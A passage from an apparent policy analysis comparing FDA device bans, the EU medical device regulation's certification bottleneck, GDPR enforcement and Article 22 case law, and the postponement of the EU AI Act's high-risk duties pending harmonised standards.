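The FDA can ban a device only if it substantially deceives patients or users about its benefits or presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury", and only if new labelling cannot correct the problem. MedTech Dive explains that the agency usually prefers other tools, such as label changes, boxed warnings and requests for a recall. *Appeals court overturns FDA's ban of electric shock*, published by the regulatory affairs society RAPS, lists the agency's three device bans.

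| Device | Ban | Main evidence | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic hair fibres, implanted in the scalp to hide baldness | 1983 | Infections and other injuries among patients, and misleading claims about the results | Still banned |
| Powdered medical gloves | 2016 | Published research on inflammation, scar tissue after surgery, and allergic reactions to latex carried by the powder | Still banned |
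| Electric shock devices for self-injurious or aggressive behaviour | 2020 | Research, an expert panel, and accounts from former patients and others | Struck down in 2021, proposed again in 2024 |

The ban on powdered gloves came 18 years after the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban on powdered latex gloves. By then, most hospitals had switched to powder-free gloves, which cost about the same. Like the surviving part of the American asbestos ban, it mainly removed a product that buyers were already abandoning.

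The ban on shock devices affected very few people, but it has been the hardest to secure. An advisory panel recommended it in 2014, and the FDA proposed it two years later (Mezher, 2016, *FDA Seeks Ban on Electric Stimulation Devices Used in Aversive Therapy*). The devices deliver a shock through electrodes on the skin when a person behaves in a way that staff want to stop. Only one institution, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, used them, on about 50 people. In its final rule, *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), the FDA concluded that labelling could not correct the risk and applied the ban to devices already in use.

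The centre sued and won in July 2021, though the appeals court did not say that the devices were safe. Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) explains that the judges held that the FDA could ban a device entirely, but could not ban it for one purpose while permitting it for others. Similar devices are sold to help people stop smoking, for example.

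Congress changed the statute in December 2022 so that the FDA could ban a device for a particular use. In March 2024, the agency again proposed banning electroshock devices. The new information it had gathered in the meantime supported its earlier findings without changing them, according to *FDA proposes new ban*, a notice from the federal Administration for Community Living. RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reported an official's estimate that around 50 people still had a treatment plan that included the devices, so the number had hardly changed since 2020.

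An official agenda gave May 2026 as the date for a final rule banning shock devices, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). PureSource News reported that the FDA missed that date too. The device was used in one building, and the agency was still trying to ban it twelve years after the panel's advice.

The EU's legislators avoided this problem by writing their AI bans around uses, such as emotion recognition at work, from the start. The American case shows why a regulator might want the power to ban specific uses, because many devices and most software have both harmless and harmful ones.

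### What the files contributed

Approval files and incident reports contributed little to these three bans, although a supporter of early process duties would hope that such records make later bans easier. The ban on hair fibres preceded the FDA's general requirement for manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, which began in December 1984. Makers of powdered gloves had cleared their products by comparing them with older gloves, which were also powdered. Such a file can show that two gloves are alike without containing anything about what the powder does inside a wound.

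The FDA's files on the shock devices were sparse and unreliable. The agency had cleared an early model in 1994, but the centre later used stronger, uncleared models. The centre made the devices itself, so it was responsible for reporting injuries from a treatment it wanted to continue. Many of the patients had difficulty communicating, which made it less likely that anyone else would report harm. The FDA therefore had to rely heavily on outsiders for evidence.

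Incident reports did more to trigger demands for evidence. By 2015 the FDA had received about 72,000 reports of malfunctioning external defibrillators over roughly a decade, and it ended their exemption from full approval. The agency had also cleared surgical mesh for vaginal repair because it was similar to older mesh. In 2008, after more than 1,000 reports of complications, it warned doctors about the mesh. In 2016 it reclassified mesh implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse as Class III. In April 2019 it ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling this mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. The order came more than ten years after the warning, but the FDA never had to prove that the mesh met the test for a ban.

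Silicone breast implants are a clearer example of the same mechanism. They were on sale in 1976 and stayed on sale without full approval, and the FDA did not call for evidence until 1991. The manufacturers' data was inadequate, so in 1992 the agency restricted the implants to clinical studies, mostly for women who needed reconstruction. In 2006 it approved two manufacturers' implants for general sale, on condition that the companies do further long-term studies.

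This was close to the supervised trial in the two-period example. Most sales stopped while a limited group of patients supplied the missing data, and the FDA could then lift the restriction without a change in the law. A ban requires the regulator to show that a product is too dangerous. The crucial difference under an approval duty is that the manufacturer has to show that it isn't, so a lack of evidence keeps it off the market. An approval duty can therefore restrict sales much as a ban does, provided that the regulator puts it into effect.

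### The European pipeline

The EU's old device rules lost much of their credibility after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, was found in 2010 to have filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A notified body had repeatedly audited the company without discovering the fraud. The Commission proposed stricter rules in 2012, and the EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation and a companion regulation on diagnostic tests in April 2017.

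Before selling a device, the manufacturer compiles a technical file with the design, a risk analysis and clinical evidence. For the simplest devices, it can usually declare compliance itself. For the rest, it pays a notified body to check its quality system and the file, much as under the AI Act. A certificate lasts up to five years and allows sales throughout the EU, but the manufacturer must keep collecting safety data and submit to regular audits.

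None of this can begin until the notified bodies have themselves been checked. Organisations that had assessed devices under the old rules had to apply for a new designation, which they could do from November 2017. Experts from their own country, other member states and the Commission then inspected them. Some left the business. The number of notified bodies for devices in Europe had already fallen from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 when applications opened, because authorities had become stricter after the implant scandal.

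The first designation of a notified body under the new Regulation came in January 2019, 20 months after the Regulation entered into force. Certificates typically took 13 to 18 months, so a manufacturer that applied to that body immediately would have received one between February and July 2020, possibly after the Regulation was due to apply on 26 May 2020.

### Why the dates moved

In April 2020 the EU postponed the application date of the Medical Device Regulation by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The shortage of notified bodies was already obvious, but the official reason was that hospitals, authorities and manufacturers had more urgent work.

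| Date | Event | Notified bodies designated under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Original application date | About a dozen |
| May 2021 | Actual application date | About 20 |
| January 2023 | Commission proposes more time for older devices | 36 |
| End of 2024 | Seven months after the old certificates were first due to lapse | About 50 |

Most existing devices could stay on sale under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest, so they did not need new ones in 2021. This prevented shortages on the first day, but it also gave manufacturers a reason to renew under the old rules while they still could. By October 2022 nearly 23,000 old certificates remained valid, and three quarters of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

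At that point the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission expected the number of certificates to reach about 7,000 by May 2024. One new certificate can replace several old ones, so the gap was smaller than it looks, but thousands of products would still have become illegal to sell within a few months.

The Council of the European Union's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) describes how, once the new rules applied, some devices ran short and manufacturers withdrew critical ones from the market. Withdrawals are most serious for devices that serve few patients, such as a heart catheter for newborns, because sales may never cover the cost of a new file.

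Members of the European Parliament called a postponement "inevitable" and wanted it tied to the risk of each device, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*. The EU agreed to this in March 2023. The Council announced in a press release, reprinted by Quality Digest, that higher-risk devices had until 31 December 2027 and medium- and lower-risk ones until 31 December 2028.

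Manufacturers got the extension only if they applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with it by 26 September that year. The first date had originally been the deadline for completing the whole process.

### A reform before the transition is over

On 16 December 2025, two years before the first of the new deadlines, the Commission proposed to rewrite large parts of the Regulation. Its evaluation had found that the rules improved safety and performance but caused high and often disproportionate costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*. The law firm adds that Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90 per cent of them small or medium-sized.

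The proposal would set time limits for conformity assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). It would also abolish the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and relax the classification of some devices (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The Commission expects savings of €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs (EU Reporter, *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules*, 2025). Spread evenly, the total would be about €87,000 per company. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, reasoning that the law's key features would stay the same.

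Member states broadly support the plan, but several fear that the Commission's proposal to lower fees for small manufacturers could threaten the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small firms themselves. The discount is meant to help manufacturers get through the bottleneck, but it could leave fewer organisations to assess them.

The proposal would also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so that manufacturers mainly deal with one set of rules. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing organisations, warns that the governments' version means fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from such checks, so its objection is predictable, but the governments themselves had worried about the cumulative effect of several simplifications.

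The reform is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Health ministers agreed on the member states' position in December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree on a common text with the member states. Meanwhile, manufacturers with a deadline at the end of 2027 must decide whether to finish an expensive file under rules that may soon become lighter.

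### Too few assessors, or too little pressure?

Many accounts blame the delay on a lack of capacity. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to bottlenecks at the notified bodies, and Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, attributes the backlogs to a shortage of these bodies. On this reading, the EU imposed duties that companies could not fulfil because there were not yet enough notified bodies.

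The early dates show that the law was planned badly. It allowed three years for the whole process, but 20 months passed before the first assessor could start work. In October 2022, about three quarters of all applications were still waiting for a certificate or had failed to get one.

But capacity alone cannot explain why so few manufacturers had applied. There were 8,120 applications, some of them for new products, while nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire. More staff at the notified bodies would not have helped to certify devices whose makers had not applied. Some companies may have been unable to find a notified body willing to take them, and the count of applications would not include them. Others had a valid certificate until 2024 and saw no reason to hurry.

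The figures after 2022 suggest that a binding deadline led manufacturers to apply faster. They filed roughly 180 applications a month between January 2019 and October 2022, then more than 800 a month over the two years that included the May 2024 deadline for applying. By late 2024 there had been about 28,000 applications and more than 10,000 certificates.

Notified bodies also issued certificates faster, with the average rising from about 44 a month to more than 300. The number of notified bodies rose by only about half in the same period, so most of the increase must have come from existing ones, which hired staff, gained experience and finished files that had been in progress for a year or more. The number of notified bodies is therefore a poor measure of capacity, because it doesn't show how many reviewers each one employs or how quickly they work.

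Capacity also depends on whether people expect the deadline to hold. Suppose a notified body can spend €1 million to hire and train ten reviewers a year before a deadline, and the reviewers will bring in €1.5 million if the deadline holds and nothing if it moves. Hiring early pays as long as the chance of a postponement is below one third. If the managers put that chance at 40 per cent, they expect only €900,000 in revenue and will wait. When enough notified bodies wait, a shortage develops and legislators have to postpone, as the managers expected. Manufacturers who prepared on time also lose out, because they have paid for certificates that their slower competitors don't yet need.

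The capacity reading fits the years before 2021 better, and the pressure reading fits the years after 2022, but they lead to compatible advice. Legislators can set an early deadline for designating assessors, a later one for manufacturers to apply, and a still later one for certificates, with at least the usual assessment time between the last two. The EU introduced a similar sequence in 2023, six years after adopting the Regulation.

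The American experience shows the risk of dropping fixed dates and waiting until the regulator is ready. The FDA was free to wait from 1976, and it did so for decades. Even the 1995 deadline made little difference, because nothing happened to any product when the agency missed it. Under the European rules, a missed deadline takes products off the market. That threat persuaded manufacturers to apply, but it also gave them their best argument for an extension, since no government wanted to be blamed for hospitals running out of devices such as catheters.

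## What happened when data protection duties all began on one date

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied all of it on 25 May 2018, after giving companies and governments two years' notice. From that day, authorities could fine a company for breaches, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The EU postponed the dates for medical devices and high-risk AI, but not this one.

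The GDPR's single start date was easier to meet. A 1995 directive had already required every member state to have a data protection authority, and companies didn't need a certificate to keep using personal data. Even so, governments were late. In January 2018 the Commission noted that only Austria and Germany had passed the national laws that had to accompany the GDPR. Slovenia did not pass its law until December 2022, and its authority could not impose the GDPR's fines before then.

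### Near-bans, vague tests and paperwork

Two of the GDPR's rules are better described as near-bans than as bright-line bans, because so much depends on their exceptions. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data about a person's health, religion or ethnic origin, but lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent. Article 22 limits decisions a computer makes alone and has three exceptions.

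Many of the other rules are open-ended. Companies must treat data "fairly" and collect only what is "necessary" for their purpose. If they rely on their own "legitimate interests", they must weigh these against the interests of the people concerned. In Kaplow's model, vague law is expensive when very many people have to apply it, and businesses have complained of this problem. According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), they said the main obstacle to consistent application was that authorities interpreted key concepts differently. For instance, the authorities in three countries each took a different view of the legal basis for using patients' data in clinical trials.

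The GDPR also contains process duties. Most organisations must keep records of how they use personal data, and they must assess the impact of any use that is likely to put people at high risk. If they lose data or someone steals it, they must tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These breach reports are the only information the regulator regularly receives under these duties. Organisations share their impact assessments only if the regulator asks for them or if they cannot reduce a high risk.

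### A limit on automated decisions, from 1978 to SCHUFA

The rule in Article 22 is much older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred judges from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that assessed that person's behaviour. Companies and public bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis.

The EU's 1995 directive spread the idea to every member state. Its Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR kept most of this wording in Article 22, which allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

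The word "solely" made the rule easy to avoid, because a bank could have a clerk confirm whatever the computer proposed and argue that a human had decided. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score fell under the rule only if the lender relied on it without any further check of its own. It was also unclear whether the rule was a ban or a right that people had to invoke.

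Authorities and courts seldom applied the GDPR's rules on automated decision-making. A 2022 review of the subject by the Future of Privacy Forum drew on just over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from across Europe, while authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year on all subjects. But Italy's authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each in 2021, partly over the algorithms that managed their riders. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated means, with human involvement that was little more than symbolic.

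The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to the German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). By then the GDPR had applied for five and a half years, and the French law was almost 46 years old.

The case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that lenders made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018. The authority took almost 20 months to reject her complaint, although Hesse had passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself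 be an automated decision.

The judges checked whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it significantly affected the person. They read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, a bank would refuse the loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

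The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to explain its score, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges therefore ruled that a score is itself a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. They also called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it.

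The rule suddenly mattered because the GDPR gives people a right to challenge an authority's decision in court, and because one applicant pursued the case for five years. The rule's wording had hardly changed since 1995, and the authority did not enforce it in this case. The AI Act contains no explicit right to challenge an authority's decision in court.

The ruling still left lenders and credit agencies some room. A score that is only one of several factors may not count as a decision. Germany also has its own law on scoring, and the judges left it to the German courts to examine whether that law meets the requirements for an exception, according to *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, an analysis by the German law firm Noerr. In February 2025 the CJEU added to the duty to explain, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated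 credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the method actually used, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what she may see.

The same reasoning applies beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the SCHUFA ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority pointed out that organisations often use AI systems in the same preparatory way. Software that ranks job applicants is an example. If an employer interviews only the people at the top of the list, the ranking may be a forbidden decision about everyone else. Until the AI Act's rules for hiring software apply, this older near-ban is one of the few rules an EU applicant can use against such a ranking.

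### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The AI part became the Regulation that postponed the high-risk rules. The data part, which is still pending, would rewrite Article 22.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. Article 22 would no longer give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but would set out when such decisions are allowed. The new wording could matter in doubtful cases, since courts generally read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that an online lender with trained loan officers does not need to leave refusals to software. The second change would remove that argument.

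The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EU institutions' own supervisor criticised several parts of the package in a joint opinion of February 2026, announced in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle and clarify when a decision counts as necessary for a contract.

Governments seemed to have doubts as well. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until Parliament has one too, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Parliament should have its position in February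 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

The package would also reduce what regulators learn about data breaches. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, and under the Commission's proposal they would have to report only those likely to cause a high risk.

### Eight years of figures

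DLA Piper surveys breach notices and fines every January. Its figures cover the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Some are estimates, because not every authority publishes complete data. Each year in the table ends in late January of the following year.

| Year | Breach notices per day | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from 25 May) | 247 | €56 million |
| 2019 | 278 | €58 million |
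| 2020 | 331 | €159 million |
| 2021 | 356 | €1.1 billion |
| 2022 | 300 | €1.6 billion |
| 2023 | 335 | €1.8 billion |
| 2024 | 363 | €1.2 billion |
| 2025 | 443 | €1.2 billion |

Companies sent hundreds of data breach notices a day from the first months, but large fines took three years to arrive. Most of the 2021 jump in fines came from two decisions, against Amazon (€746 million) and WhatsApp (€225 million).

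Data protection authorities also grew. In its first review, in 2020, the European Commission calculated that their combined staff had risen by 42 per cent and their budgets by 49 per cent between 2016 and 2019. In its second review, it found that all but two authorities had gained staff between 2020 and 2024, by more than 25 per cent in 14 member states. Ireland's authority grew most, by 79 per cent, while the Czech one shrank slightly.

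Most authorities still consider themselves short of staff, and only five told the EDPB that they had enough. *GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024) reports that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) heard much the same in 70 interviews with officials from all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Public bodies have an interest in reporting shortages, but the officials' complaints were fairly specific. They said they lacked specialists in new technologies, partly because private companies pay better.

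Data protection authorities also had less time for their own investigations because they have to handle every complaint, including many that officials considered trivial or unfounded. Those investigations matter because people often don't know that a company has misused their data. In 2022 the authorities of Germany and Italy each received more than 30,000 complaints. The median time to close a complaint ranged from one month in Denmark to twelve months in the slowest country.

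Fines became more frequent. In its first review, the Commission counted 785 fines by November 2019. In its second, it counted more than 6,680, worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland had imposed two thirds of that sum. Germany imposed the most fines, 2,106, but they were far smaller than Ireland's.

The total of fines imposed is a poor guide to what companies have paid. An Irish fine becomes payable only after a court has confirmed it, and an appeal can delay that for years. Irish newspapers reported in early 2026 that Ireland's data protection authority had imposed just over €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or half a per cent. Companies may still change their behaviour because of a fine they are contesting.

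### The bottleneck at the lead authority

Ireland's share is so large because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case. That country is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and many other large technology companies, and Luxembourg for Amazon. A few officials in two small countries therefore handle many of the cases that affect the most people.

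The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. By November 2023, lead authorities had issued about 1,500 drafts, and 990 of them had led to a final decision that a company had broken the law. The EDPB had settled nine disputes, and each time it told the lead authority to change its draft.

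Complaints filed in the GDPR's first days show how much this procedure can matter. On 25 May 2018 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that Google, Facebook and Instagram forced users to consent to the use of their data. France's authority could handle the Google complaint itself because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, and it fined Google €50 million in under eight months. The complaints against Facebook and Instagram went to the Irish authority, which completed its draft decisions in October 2021. Other authorities objected, and the final decisions came at the end of 2022, more than four and a half years after the complaints. The Irish draft had proposed fining Facebook €28 million to €36 million, but the fine rose to €210 million after the EDPB intervened.

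The cases raised different legal questions, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap. But Ireland's data protection authority closes at least half of its complaints within three months, so it is not slow in general. Large cross-border cases are slow because a company with expensive lawyers can contest every step, and because the authorities follow different national procedures.

The Commission proposed a remedy in July 2023, and the EU adopted it in November 2025 as a regulation on cross-border procedure. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and when each side may comment, and a shorter procedure for simple cases. These rules, which authorities needed to work together efficiently, apply from 2 April 2027, almost nine years after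 companies' duties under the GDPR all began on one day.

### Did the single date build capacity faster?

The staffing figures could support the case for a single start date. Staff numbers rose by 42 per cent over the three years around May 2018, or about 12 per cent a year. From 2020 to 2024, they rose by at most 25 per cent in almost half the member states, or less than 6 per cent a year. Governments seem to have hired fastest around the start date. They also began early. Ireland, for example, raised its authority's budget from €1.9 million in 2014 to €7.5 million in 2017, before the GDPR applied.

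The GDPR started on the same date in every member state, so there are no figures from a staged start to compare with these. The figures are consistent with the idea that a firm date makes governments spend money. But a staged law with an equally firm first date might have had the same effect, so they do not show that the date had to cover every duty.

The older authorities offer a partial comparison. If capacity had come mainly from the start date, decades of experience should have given an authority little advantage. France's authority, founded in 1978, had 198 staff in 2017 and 199 in 2018, while complaints rose by about a third. It still fined Google within eight months of the GDPR taking effect. The Irish authority was growing much faster, but it had no power to impose such fines before May 2018. It needed two years to learn what the French authority already knew how to do, and issued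 its first fine under the GDPR in 2020.

An authority's age does not explain everything, however. Sweden's authority dates from 1973, yet it increased its staff by 57 per cent between 2020 and 2024, as much as Estonia's, which is a generation younger. Hesse's long tradition of data protection did not help the woman who complained about SCHUFA.

The Netherlands comes closest to a test of introducing duties in stages, because it required organisations to report data breaches from January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR did. Dutch organisations sent about 5,700 notices in the first year, 10,000 in the second and 20,900 in 2018. In the GDPR's first 20 months they sent roughly 40,000, compared with about 3,500 in France, which has almost four times as many people. The Dutch may be more willing to report, or may interpret the duty more strictly, but the two-year head start probably helped.

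Receiving all these notices did not make the Dutch authority a forceful regulator. In 2022 it received more than 13,000 complaints and took only 17 corrective measures, such as fines, reprimands and orders. Spain's authority received about 15,000 complaints that year and took 774 corrective measures. Spain had been fining companies over personal data since the 1990s, and its authority closed half of its complaints within six weeks. The Dutch authority had far more information because of its head start, but the Spanish authority had the staff and routines to turn complaints into decisions.

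## Why the duties for high-risk AI were postponed

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on several other organisations finishing their work first, whereas companies could start complying with the GDPR without waiting for anyone else. On 2 August 2026, when the rules for uses such as hiring were originally due to start, companies had no harmonised standard to follow.

### What has to be ready first

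The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot test for this until it knows which errors to count, whose applications to test on, and how many errors are too many. The legislators left such details to harmonised standards.

The European Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards. Their joint committee on AI, which has existed since June 2021 according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, drafts a standard. National standards organisations then collect public comments, and the members normally take a final vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard can presume that they comply only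 after this citation.

Under the European Union's amending Regulation, manufacturers of some regulated products can check the AI in them without an outside body, known as a notified body, only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements. A company that complies in some other way may lose this cheaper procedure. If such standards and specifications are missing, more companies need a notified body.

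The notified bodies may not be ready either. Those that already check products such as toys or medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. One that applies on the last day will have about six months before the rules for regulated products start. Under the medical device rules, the first designation came 14 months after applications opened. The EU hopes to speed this up by allowing a single application for both kinds of designation. Meanwhile, these bodies may assess AI under their existing designation, but according to the Regulation's recitals only for 18 months from July 2026, which ends before the duties begin.

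Companies also need guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and they need national authorities to answer their questions. The table's dates for standards come from the European Parliament's briefing and from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws. The dates for the guidelines come from Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* and the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

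| What companies were waiting for | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | April 2025, later August 2025 | The Commission cited the first one on 14 October 2026; the rest were still in development that month |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Only eight countries were on the Commission's list of contact points in April 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission had released a draft by mid-June 2026 |

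### Why the standards were late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began working from a draft. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In April 2025 they expected the remaining steps to take much of that year and, for some standards, part of 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

Two months later, the Commission replaced its request with a new one covering ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set the deadline at 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had already made clear they could not finish by then.

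The committee's secretariat explained the delay in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that agreement among so many interests takes time, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The committee also had a lot of other work. A list on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows 35 standards in development and a finished one on the skills of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the Commission's ten areas.

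In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and members could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. The committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. This saves months, but companies may have to adapt to a second version soon after the first.

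The hurry also caused conflict. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith described heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. A small group can finish a standard sooner, but trade unions and consumer groups then have less influence over what "appropriate" accuracy means for the people they represent.

EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, covers quality management. It sets out how a company should organise its procedures and documents (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), but not how accurate a hiring tool must be. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it three months later, almost 41 months after the first request.

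The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Several other standards may not be ready until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

### A date that depends on standards, or a fixed one

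On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would first confirm that enough standards, guidelines or similar aids were available. The duties would start six months later for listed uses such as hiring and twelve months later for regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

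The member states and Parliament kept those final dates and dropped the mechanism. They agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Parliament announced that it had approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU approved it on 29 June. Without a new law by 2 August, the original rules would have applied.

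The two designs create different incentives. The table compares them for listed uses according to when the standards and guidelines are ready, assuming that the Commission confirms their readiness the same day.

| Standards and guidelines ready | Start under the Commission's plan | Time to prepare | Start under the fixed date | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2027 | 2 July 2027 | 6 months | 2 December 2027 | 11 months |
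| 2 May 2027 | 2 November 2027 | 6 months | 2 December 2027 | 7 months |
| 2 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 3 months | 2 December 2027 | 3 months |

Some of the people who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them. Under the Commission's plan, finishing in May instead of January would have given these companies four more months without duties, whereas under the fixed date it leaves them four fewer months to prepare. This difference matters even if nobody stalls deliberately, because experts who lose nothing by waiting have less reason to give way in a dispute.

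Under its plan, the Commission could also have postponed the law by issuing its own guidelines late. A notified body deciding whether to hire staff in 2026 would not have known whether its customers needed certificates in mid-2027 or at the end of that year.

But the plan had one advantage for companies, which would get at least six months between the standards and the start of the rules unless the final date arrived first. Small firms without their own compliance experts rely on standards most. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, for this reason wanted to link the dates to standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that became law.

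In practice, the start date would probably have been about the same. If the remaining standards are finished in April 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, six months of preparation would end in January 2028, after the final date for listed uses. The Commission could have started the rules much earlier only by accepting guidelines instead of standards.

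A fixed date helps only if people expect it to hold. The EU has now postponed this one once, and managers at notified bodies who remember the medical device extensions may reasonably expect it to do so again.

### Arguments for and against the delay

The legislators concluded in Recital 40 of the amending Regulation that, because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, keeping the August 2026 date would have jeopardised the rules' effective start and could have raised costs significantly.

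The German digital industry association Bitkom called for a 24-month delay in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, but the law gave 16 months for listed uses and 12 for regulated products. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about a study based on interviews with 23 AI providers, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to put a single standard into practice. On that estimate, companies could not have been ready by August 2026 even if the committee had finished most standards in late 2025 or early 2026, as scheduled.

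According to Niestadt, the Commission expected the later dates to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have compared these savings with the disadvantages for people such as job applicants. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare, but within months the member states and Parliament adopted an alternative, replacing the Commission's mechanism with fixed dates.

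Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported criticism that the changes weakened human rights protections in favour of companies, and cited pressure from technology firms and diplomats. Not all small firms wanted a delay either. In the Commission's consultation, they mainly asked for guidance and simpler procedures instead of changes to the law.

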